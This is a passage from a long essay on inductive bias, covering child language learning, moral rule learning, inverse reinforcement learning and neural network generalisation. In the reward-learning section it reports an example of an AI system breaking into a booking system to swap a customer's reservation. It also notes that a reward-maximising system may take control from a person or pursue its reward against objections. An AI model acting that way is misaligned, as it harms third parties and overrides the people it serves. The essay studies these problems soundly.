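*Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), the first version of the study, used 10,082 sentences from recordings of nine mothers talking to children aged between thirteen and twenty-one months. None of the sentences was a deciding yes/no question. The model estimated the probability of each word given the word before it, and multiplied these to get a probability for the whole sentence. The test used 100 pairs of new questions, each with a correct and an incorrect version, such as "Is the cat that is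 in the game old?" and "Is the cat that in the game is old?" The model gave the correct version the higher probability in 95 pairs. A model that used the two preceding words did so in 92.

The later journal article, *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), reported 96% accuracy for word pairs and concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell correct questions from incorrect ones. It added that simple neural networks could use the same cues.

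Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87%, and then worked out where the successes came from. "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" share most of their word pairs. The correct version has "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt" where the incorrect one has "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt".

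Most of these pairs never occurred in the recordings. To avoid giving them a probability of zero, the model averages the frequency of the pair with the frequency of its second word alone. "Is crying" and "who crying" end in the same word, so if neither pair occurred, they get the same score and cancel out. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel out as well. The remaining pairs, "who is" and "crying is", also end in the same word, but mothers had said "who is" 12 times and never "crying is", so the correct sentence gets the higher probability.

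The correct version of every test question contained "who is" or "that is", and that word pair accounted for 80 of the 87 successes. But none of the mothers had used either phrase to begin a clause like "who is crying". All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from sentences such as "That is a rose." The model did well because English happens to use the same words for these different purposes. In Finnish or Hebrew, where the word that introduces such a clause has no homonym, the model would not have had this help.

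Kam and colleagues checked this by giving "who" and "that" a separate label whenever the word introduced a clause. They also tried other questions that follow the same grammatical rule.

| Test questions | Correct | Incorrect | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| The same type, with "who" and "that" labelled by their job | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
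| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions, in which the main verb moves | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

A learner that had the rule would handle all of these, but the word-pair model had only a cue that worked on the sentences its designers had chosen. Kam and colleagues did not claim that richer statistics must fail too, since they had tested only the simplest kind on a small set of recordings.

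Crain and Nakayama's prompts contained the same cue, which may be why the children never said "who watching". A 2008 study by Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine used auxiliaries other than "is", and some of its six- and seven-year-olds occasionally made the error that Crain and Nakayama never heard. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) quotes one example: "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" "Who run" is an ordinary pair of words in English, as in "people who run", so the pair itself would not put a child off. These occasional errors count against the idea that children cannot consider a rule based on word order.

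### Comparing whole grammars

Perfors and colleagues thought it a mistake to ask how children learn one rule in isolation. A child has to learn a whole grammar, and evidence about one part can support another. They asked whether a learner could work out from ordinary speech that sentences consist of phrases inside other phrases. If it could, it might hardly need to hear the questions that show which rule is correct.

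Their learner could represent both linear grammars, which describe a sentence as a sequence of words, and hierarchical grammars, which build it from phrases that can contain other phrases. It had no built-in preference for either kind in language. As data, the researchers used what adults had said to Adam, the boy in Legate and Yang's count, replacing each word with its part of speech, so that "the dog barks" became "article, noun, verb".

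The learner scored each grammar by how simple it was and how closely it fitted the data. A grammar that lists every sentence Adam heard fits perfectly, but it is as long as the list and allows nothing new. A grammar that allows any words in any order is very short, but almost everything it allows is nonsense that nobody says, so the size principle counts heavily against it. The best grammar lies between the two.

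On this measure, the hierarchical grammar beat the linear ones, even with only a few hours of conversation as data. It won because it describes a phrase like "the boy who is smiling" once and reuses it as a subject, as an object and after prepositions, while a linear grammar has to describe the same sequence again in each position. Reuse also explains why the winning grammar, unlike the best linear ones, allowed "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" and not "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", although the data contained no question of this type.

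So a general preference for simple descriptions that fit the data can favour phrases over word order, contrary to the claim that only a bias specific to language could do so. Perfors and colleagues also found that learning the general principle may take less data than learning all the particular rules, because every sentence gives evidence about the principle.

Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky replied in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011) that this answered a different question. They had never doubted that children treat sentences as phrases. They wanted to know why the rules of grammar refer to those phrases, when a child who knows all about phrases could still adopt the rule "move the first auxiliary". Perfors and colleagues' grammars contain no rules for turning statements into questions, so comparing them could not answer that question.

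Their best example is "Can eagles that fly eat?" It could come from "Eagles that fly can eat" by moving the main-clause auxiliary, or from "Eagles that can fly eat" by moving the first auxiliary. Yet English speakers understand it only as a question about whether the eagles can eat. A model that sorts good strings of words from bad ones cannot explain this, because both rules produce the same string. Children have to learn which meanings a sentence cannot have, and neither word-pair statistics nor Perfors and colleagues' grammars represent meaning.

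Berwick and colleagues also objected that the learner started with too much. It could already represent hierarchical grammars and had to choose one from a set. Perfors and colleagues accept that a learner can learn only the structures it can represent. They argue, however, that a learner can be able to represent phrases without being bound to use them, and that people use hierarchies for many things besides language, such as family trees and plans. But the learner was also given each word's part of speech, while a child has to discover which words are nouns.

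I therefore think the comparison is good evidence against the claim that a learner could not arrive at phrases by general means, but it provides little evidence about how children learn to form or understand questions.

### Do children's moral judgements outrun their teaching?

In *Moral Competence* (1999), the philosopher Susan Dwyer argued about morality in a way that closely follows Chomsky's argument about grammar. Parents give children many orders and reproaches, such as "Don't hit your sister" and "That wasn't nice", but rarely explain the principles behind them. They also mix moral rules with rules about table manners. Children nevertheless come to tell moral rules from conventions, and to judge cases nobody has discussed with them. Dwyer concluded that they must bring some moral knowledge of their own.

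The legal scholar John Mikhail developed the idea in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007). He cited research in which children of three or four judged two acts with the same result differently because the person's intention differed. He also cited adults' reactions to imaginary cases about runaway trains. Most people think it is permissible to divert a train from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop it by throwing a man into its path. Few can state a principle that explains both answers. Mikhail argued that people apply rules they were never taught, including one that treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, and that at least some of these rules are innate.

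Like the argument about grammar, this one also needs the claim that no general way of learning would take children to the same place.

Shaun Nichols, Victor Kumar and colleagues challenged that claim in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They studied the difference between doing something and allowing it to happen. Suppose a new pupil sees three children get into trouble for opening the school gate. All three cases fit an act-based rule, which covers only what a person does and so forbids opening the gate. They also fit a consequence-based rule, which also covers letting the outcome happen and so forbids walking past an open gate without closing it too.

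The size principle applies here as it does to sentences. If the wider rule covers twice as many possible offences, each offence of opening the gate favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, and five of them favour it by 32 to 1. The pupil can learn the narrower rule without a lesson on the moral difference between doing and allowing, as long as nobody ever gets into trouble for leaving the gate open.

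Nichols and colleagues found that in recorded speech to children, what adults say about breaking rules overwhelmingly concerns things people do rather than things they allow to happen. They then taught adults unfamiliar rules through examples of violations, and asked whether someone who merely allowed the outcome had also broken the rule. People tended to say no when all the examples were actions, and yes when the examples included someone who had allowed the outcome. They were sensitive to the pattern of examples, as the statistical account predicts.

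But participants settled on the narrower rule after a single example of an action. The size principle can't easily explain this, since one example would favour that rule by only 2 to 1 in the school-gate case. They must have leaned towards act-based rules before they saw any evidence, and a defender of innate moral knowledge could say that this was the bias Dwyer and Mikhail had in mind.

Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested another explanation in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017). Most rules people come across are act-based, so people may have learned to expect new rules to be act-based too. Ayars and Nichols took the idea from Goodman, who called a generalisation about other generalisations an overhypothesis. For example, someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds only one colour in each will expect the next bag to be all one colour too, and will need to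 see just one marble to know which colour.

In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

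These experiments show that experience can shift the lean quite quickly, but not that experience created it, because people could also revise an innate expectation when given evidence. The participants were adults with decades of experience with rules, and the rules in the experiments were mostly arbitrary. Learning how far a rule extends is also a smaller task than coming to care whether anyone gets hurt. The assumption that examples are random is as doubtful here as in grammar. A parent notices the child who breaks a vase more readily than the child who watches it fall, so a lack of scolding for the second child may be weak evidence about the rule.

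Still, given the overhypothesis, a defender of innate knowledge has to show more than that a bias is specific to moral rules. Such a bias can come from experience with earlier moral rules, just as a child's expectation that English works in phrases can come from English. By 2017, both sides accepted that learners need a bias to get from a few examples to a rule. They disagreed about which bias it was, whether it applied only to language or morals, and whether a general learner could have acquired it.

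## 2000 to 2023: why observed behaviour does not fix an agent's goals

The pupils at the school gate learn a rule about what people may do. An observer might instead want to infer what a person is trying to achieve from their actions alone. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. It infers the reward function that a policy serves, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function. Engineers would like to solve the inverse problem because it is easier to show a machine good driving than to write down a reward function for it.

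In the standard setting, an agent is in one of several states, takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward for the move. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

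Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and looked for the rewards that would make its policy optimal. A reward of zero for every move always qualifies, because every policy then earns the same total, so a careful driver and a reckless one are both optimal. Many other rewards usually qualify too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it is an inductive bias, because the observed behaviour doesn't show that the agent's real reward has large margins.

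### Two rewards for one route

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had already found a large family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Engineers often speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards along the way, and they need to know which extras will not change what the agent ends up doing. The optimal policy stays the same if they assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′.

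Suppose the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and onwards. Its first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. Its second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which after discounting is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. After n moves, the same cancellation leaves only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, or is zero as soon as the agent reaches a final state with a potential of zero. The total for every route from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so which routes are best does not change.

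Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can either go straight to an office, where its work ends, or collect coffee from a kitchen first. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the hall, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the office.

| Move | Delivery reward | Added by the potentials | Kitchen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | 6 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
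| Kitchen to office | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 1.8 − 10 = −8.2 | −8.2 |

Under the delivery reward, going through the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going straight to the office is worth 6. Under the kitchen reward, the same routes are worth 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and 4. Each route is worth 2 less, which is the potential of the hall, so the robot fetches the coffee under both rewards. Most people would still describe the two goals differently, because one robot is rewarded for bringing coffee to the office and the other for entering the kitchen, with nothing for the delivery.

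A robot with the kitchen reward does not profit from walking in and out of the kitchen all day, because it loses 8.2 in reward when it leaves for the hall, which cancels the gain from entering. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves around a loop can still earn reward, and that only the discounted sum prevents the agent from profiting by repeating the loop.

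Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that is not of this form may lead to a worse policy, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

### When the kitchen door locks

Now suppose the kitchen door is altered so that it locks behind the robot, which can then only wait inside. Neither reward in the table has an entry for waiting, because the robot could not wait before. If waiting earns zero, a robot with the delivery reward gets 0 for entering the kitchen and 6 for going straight to the office, so it goes straight to the office. A robot with the kitchen reward gets 7 for the kitchen and 4 for the office, so it enters the kitchen and stays there.

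This doesn't contradict the theorem. Applying the recipe to waiting in the kitchen gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step. With that entry added, the locked kitchen is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and the second robot goes to the office too. But no amount of watching the robot in the old building could show whether waiting was worth −1 or 0. The two rewards can also lead to different behaviour if the robot only becomes less patient. With γ = 0.5 and the old door, the delivery reward makes the kitchen route worth 5 against 6, while the kitchen reward still makes it worth 7 against 4.

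Chance creates another kind of ambiguity. If a vending machine gives coffee half the time and tea the other half, a reward of 10 for coffee and 0 for tea makes pressing the button worth 5 on average. So does a reward of 0 for coffee and 10 for tea, or 1,000 for coffee and −990 for tea. An agent that maximises its average reward behaves identically under all three. If the machine starts giving coffee nine times out of ten, the same press is worth 9, 1 or 801 on average, respectively.

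### Which differences stay open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about an agent's reward function remains when an observer has unlimited data. The amount depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions.

If the agent always acts optimally, its policy shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much. The robot in the hall would choose the kitchen, worth 9, whether the direct route was worth 8.99 or minus a million. Skalse and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. This rules out the zero reward in the coffee example, since a robot indifferent between the routes would sometimes skip the kitchen.

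An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. Many researchers model people as "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one, and do so less often the more it would cost them. The odds of one action over another are e raised to the power β times the difference in their value, where β measures how reliable the agent is. With β = 1, the robot's 3-point advantage for the kitchen gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. If the advantage were only 0.1, it would choose the direct route almost half the time. The frequency of its mistakes thus measures how much it prefers the kitchen. Given β, Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy fixes the reward except for potentials, as in the kitchen example, and averages over chance, as in the vending machine. (Without β even the scale is open, because doubling all rewards and halving β gives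 the same odds.)

These remaining differences are harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. Someone who wants a robot to act optimally in the same building does not need to know whether it has the delivery reward or the kitchen reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data are good enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment they came from. One exception is error-free human comparisons, which give only an order of preference and so cannot show how much risk is worth taking.

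The same differences can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an observer knows only each action's average reward over its possible outcomes, then wherever the probabilities of those outcomes change, the learned reward can give the action any average value. This generalises the vending machine example. The result requires a reward that can vary with where an action leads; if the reward depends only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears. The researchers also note that where the new environment has very different states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

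### The same behaviour from opposite goals

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. This assumption is doubtful for people, because they forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without this knowledge.

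They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's intelligence and biases. Behaviour reveals only the combined result, p(R). A rational agent chooses the actions that give the most reward, while an anti-rational agent chooses those that give the least. If the anti-rational agent's reward function is the negative of the rational agent's, the two do exactly the same things. For the coffee robot, the routes would be worth −9 and −6, and an anti-rational agent would take the kitchen route, just as before, because its total is lower.

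Any reward can explain any behaviour, because someone can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. This ambiguity remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The reward therefore cannot be identified from behaviour, however much of it is observed.

An AI system also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy that suits every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available. For any policy the system follows, there is some reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the highest that any policy could have under any reward.

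People sometimes act alike for opposite reasons, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and have worked out the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. In this hand, her gain under one goal exactly equals her loss under the other.

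### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple hypotheses does not help an observer show that Alice wants money. That preference does weaken the no-free-lunch theorem, as we saw with the compressed photographs. An observer might also appeal to it because people rarely fail at everything they try, so an explanation in which someone pursues the opposite of their apparent goals and always fails looks far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so a pair with a shorter program counts as simpler.

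Start with the shortest program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward produces the person's complete policy. A few more lines of code can then turn that policy into any of these pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action they actually take, 0 for others | They want exactly what they do |
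| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action they actually take, 0 for others | They want anything except what they do |

All three fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but none is useful for deciding how to help someone. An AI system that relied on the second would help a smoker keep smoking even if the smoker wanted to quit. Each pair needs only a few extra lines, so it is at most slightly longer than the shortest possible pair. Similarly, putting a minus sign before both the planner and the reward turns any sensible pair into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

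Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the first of these pairs, because running it takes about as long as computing the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this argument to the other two pairs by assuming that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

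This reasoning proves that the useless pairs are almost as short as possible, but not that they are shorter than the sensible pair. If the shortest way to compute a person's behaviour is to run a model of their imperfect planning on the things they care about, then each useless pair contains that program plus a few extra lines, and a learner that always takes the shortest pair would choose the sensible one.

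Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the useless ones, which they only conjecture. They point out that describing human bias takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about digits from their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that after thousands of years of thought, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from what they do. Both points show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture depends on how much more complex the pair is than the behaviour.

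Their better argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Observers from different cultures explain the same act differently, and people sometimes change their minds about whether their own choice was reasonable. If two observers can agree about everything a person does and still disagree about which acts were mistakes, a program that separates the mistakes from the rest must contain information that the behaviour does not supply. This makes the conjecture plausible, though the shortest program for the behaviour might still happen to separate them in a way most people would accept.

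Their point about opposite goals holds up better, because it does not need the conjecture. Under the usual simplicity measure, each additional bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a couple of minus signs could in principle make one pair less probable than the other. But the programming language determines which pair needs them. Engineers write goals as losses to minimise as readily as rewards to maximise, and the code for finding a minimum is no longer than the code for finding a maximum. As with "drab" oatmeal, simplicity favours one answer only after someone has chosen the language. Choosing the wrong pair would be about as bad a mistake as possible, because the system would work for the opposite of what the person wants.

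One could build equally silly explanations in physics, such as a law of nature that lists every event and needs no initial conditions, yet physicists still trust simplicity. But they mainly want to predict what will happen, and a theory that does this gives them most of what they need. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, stresses that people who want to satisfy someone's preferences need something other than predictions. The useless pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so no failed prediction can eliminate them.

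### Watching in more places

People can often tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Every practical method for inferring rewards makes at least one such assumption, even if only that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

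Suppose we make that assumption and watch the agent in many environments. Watching the robot when the door is locked will show whether it has the kitchen reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 paper by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which shows that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities can work out the reward, except for an added constant and a positive multiplier. Neither affects what the agent prefers.

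This works only if the agent acts optimally everywhere and keeps the same reward. Watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards shows whether she is after his money only if we already assume that she acts sensibly on what she sees. Her play at every table would fit equally well if she had the opposite goal and consistently acted against it. Assuming a constant reward is also a problem. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring what people care about in order to build AI systems that outperform them, considers placing a person in arbitrary simulated situations with fake memories. A reader objected that someone with different memories may be a different person with different values, in which case the observer would be attributing evidence about several people to one.

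### If the model of human error is wrong

Researchers can also assume that people err in a known way. The Boltzmann model treats errors as noise and assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which rules out a person who reliably fails at everything. The model gives wrong results when people keep making the same mistake.

A man might pass a bakery on his way home every evening. He would rather not eat a doughnut, and says so each morning, but he gives in to the smell nine evenings out of ten. An observer who assumes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 reads odds of 9 to 1 as a preference of about 2.2 points for the doughnut. After ten evenings and nine doughnuts, the data favour this over an equally strong preference for going without by 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. Because the observer's model of human error is wrong, more data will only strengthen the wrong conclusion.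 With an ambiguity about potentials, the observer can at least see that the question is still open.

Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeated mistakes can distort inferences of this kind. Evans and colleagues instead built specific biases into the model, including short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred these together with the person's preferences. Such a model can represent the man as giving in to temptation, an explanation supported if he sometimes takes a longer way home to avoid the bakery. But it can only detect biases that its designers thought to include. An anonymous conference submission from 2019, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, allows more freedom by starting with noisy rationality and adapting the model of the planner to what the person does. This method still relies on the assumption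 that the true planner is not too far from that starting point.

The opposite error can also do harm. If the man really likes doughnuts and an AI system classes his visits to the bakery as weakness, it may try to stop him for his own good. The system's model of human error determines which choices it will respect and which it will try to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system which aims to maximise an irrational person's inferred reward has a reason to take control away from that person, because it could then get more of that reward. They cite Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) for the warning that a system with the wrong model of what a person values can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

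A person can also be mistaken about what happened. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. If the learner assumes that the user knew everything the system did, it will infer that the user approves of taking other customers' reservations.

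### Settling for less than the true reward

Some researchers do not try to find the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for many purposes. But the proof only guarantees that the policy nearly matches the expert's performance, so a system that learns from someone with bad habits may copy those too. To do better than the expert, the system has to know which habits are bad, which again requires a model of human error.

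Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 that a learner should keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. A robot facing a newly locked door could then detect its own uncertainty about what to do. But data cannot change the relative probability of two rewards that predict the same behaviour. If the learner starts by assigning the delivery reward twice the probability of the kitchen reward, it will still do so after a million trips through the old door, and its decision at the new one will depend on that starting assumption.

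One could also trust what people say more than what they do. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested asking people how they want their lives to go and using the answers to guide the rest of the inference. The post's author replied that this too is a model of error, since it assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except when talking about their lives. The author thought it was better than most such models but could still be wrong. For example, people might say they don't want an AI system to persuade them when they would be better off hearing its arguments.

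By 2024, language models had learned a great deal about human wishes from text, which suggested another way to supply the missing assumptions. Dragan recalls worrying around 2015 that a robot told to tidy a room might knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that anyone cared about it. A language model can now predict that the owner probably does. She thinks asking the model what people want is promising, but in her example a model's answer to a moral question changed from no to yes when the prompt stopped asking for an explanation. She also notes that developers usually train a system to score well on a reward learned from human feedback, rather than to do what it predicts people want. The system may then pursue that reward even when it could predict that people would object.

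## 2016 to 2025: why networks that can fit any data still generalise

Someone who infers a person's goals from behaviour has to make an assumption about human error, but can write it down. A neural network relies on unstated assumptions, called its inductive bias, which result from the architecture (how the weights connect inputs to outputs), starting weights and training procedure that its designers choose. In 2016, an experiment with random labels showed that this bias must account for far more of a network's ability to generalise than most researchers had thought.

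### Photographs with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks again. Nothing about a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can only get these examples right by memorising them.

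| Network | Real labels: training | Real labels: new photographs | Random labels: training | Random labels: new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, with no parts designed for images | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

On new photographs, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. But they fitted their training labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only modestly more training time. The networks also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

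The researchers also tried randomising only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. They had evidently learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions.

### The explanation that failed

When the paper appeared at a conference in 2017, the standard explanation of why learners generalise was that their hypothesis space is small compared with their data. Suppose a rule gets 20% of new cases wrong. The chance that it gets 50 randomly drawn training examples right is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. If the hypothesis space contains 1,000 rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all 50 examples is at most 1,000 in 70,000, or 1.4%. We can therefore be fairly confident that a rule that fits them all is better than this. With 100 million rules, the same calculation gives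 an upper limit above 1, so it doesn't rule out a bad rule fitting by chance.

Rademacher complexity, one of statisticians' subtler measures of size than the number of rules, is how well the best rule in the space can match random labels. Zhang and colleagues tested almost exactly this. For a network that matches random labels perfectly, the measure is close to its maximum of 1, so the guarantee based on it places no useful limit on the network's error on new data.

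Zhang and colleagues' results count against two obvious ways to save the explanation. The first is that gradient descent might reach only a small part of the hypothesis space, making the space small in practice. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the experiment rules this out because gradient descent itself found the weights that memorised the random labels, so the part it can reach is also too large. The second is that generalisation might come from regularisation, meaning techniques that engineers add to training to prevent memorising, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. But when Zhang and colleagues turned these techniques off, the small Inception network's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 78% to 60%, but guessing there gets 0.1%.

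The old theorems are still true. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a learner needs a small hypothesis space for a guarantee that it will generalise, and that a learner without this guarantee can still do well. But the size of the space couldn't explain why these networks did well. The explanation had to lie in which rule a network ends up with, out of the many that fit its training data.

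### Two weights and one example

A very small model illustrates how training can lead to one rule when many fit the data. It multiplies its first input by a weight w₁ and its second by a weight w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the desired output 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly.

Both inputs in the example are 1, so gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0), the output is too low, and both rise until they reach (1, 1). If they start at (3, 0), the output is too high, and both fall by 0.5, to (2.5, −0.5). Both final pairs fit the example, but on the new input (1, −1), where the output is w₁ − w₂, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3. Training never changed the difference between the weights, so each model still gives the answer its starting weights gave on this input.

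More examples with two equal inputs would not settle this, however many there were, just as more breakfasts do not help in a kitchen that never serves hot, bright oatmeal. A single example with unequal inputs would be enough.

One account of generalisation is that the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) has a useful bias of this kind in large networks too. Zhang and colleagues show that for models like the one above, with any number of weights, gradient descent starting at zero reaches whichever of the solutions that fit the data has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The norm is about 1.4 for (1, 1) and 2.5 for (2.5, −0.5). Small weights tend to make outputs change gradually as inputs change, which sounds like a sensible way to extrapolate.

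However, which solution has the smallest weights depends on how the model is written. Suppose an engineer writes w₂ as 2v and trains v instead. A change in v affects the output twice as much as the same change in w₁, so gradient descent moves v twice as far as w₁. Since w₂ is 2v, it moves four times as far as w₁. Starting from zero, the model ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 1.6, and its output on (1, −1) is −1.2 instead of 0. The available rules, the training example and the initial outputs are the same as before, so the different result comes only from the change in notation, as with "green" and "grue".

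Zhang and colleagues also found that a smaller norm does not always mean better generalisation. They fitted a much larger version of the two-weight model to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Processing the images before fitting raised the solution's norm from 220 to 390 but halved the error rate on new digits, from 1.2% to 0.6%. They called the norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

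### Simple rules have more weights to their name

Another account is that networks generalise mostly because of their architecture. Different settings of the weights can produce the same rule, and some rules correspond to far more settings than others.

This happens even with a single artificial neuron that classifies bowls of oatmeal. The neuron multiplies each of a bowl's three digits by a weight, adds a fourth number and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If each of the four numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 settings. The 30 that fit the six bad bowls divide among the four remaining rules as follows.

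| Rule | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | 28 |
| Only hot, bright bowls that reek are tasty | 0 |
| Only hot, bright bowls that do not reek are tasty | 1 |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty, and no others | 1 |

Someone who tries settings at random and stops at the first one that fits will therefore get "no bowl is tasty" 14 times out of 15, even with no preference for simple rules.

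Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2019 that large networks are also biased towards simple functions. If researchers pick a network's weights at random, some functions come up many orders of magnitude more often than others, and a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews this line of work. In 2021, Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that gradient descent chooses among functions that fit the data much as random sampling would, although their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues reported that altering networks to weaken their bias towards simple functions also made them generalise worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed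 the bias and observed the effect.

The table of image networks also suggests that architecture matters. All three networks fitted the same 50,000 real labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs ranged from 52% to 86%. They were trained in much the same way, so the difference must come mainly from their architecture.

### Networks found by guessing

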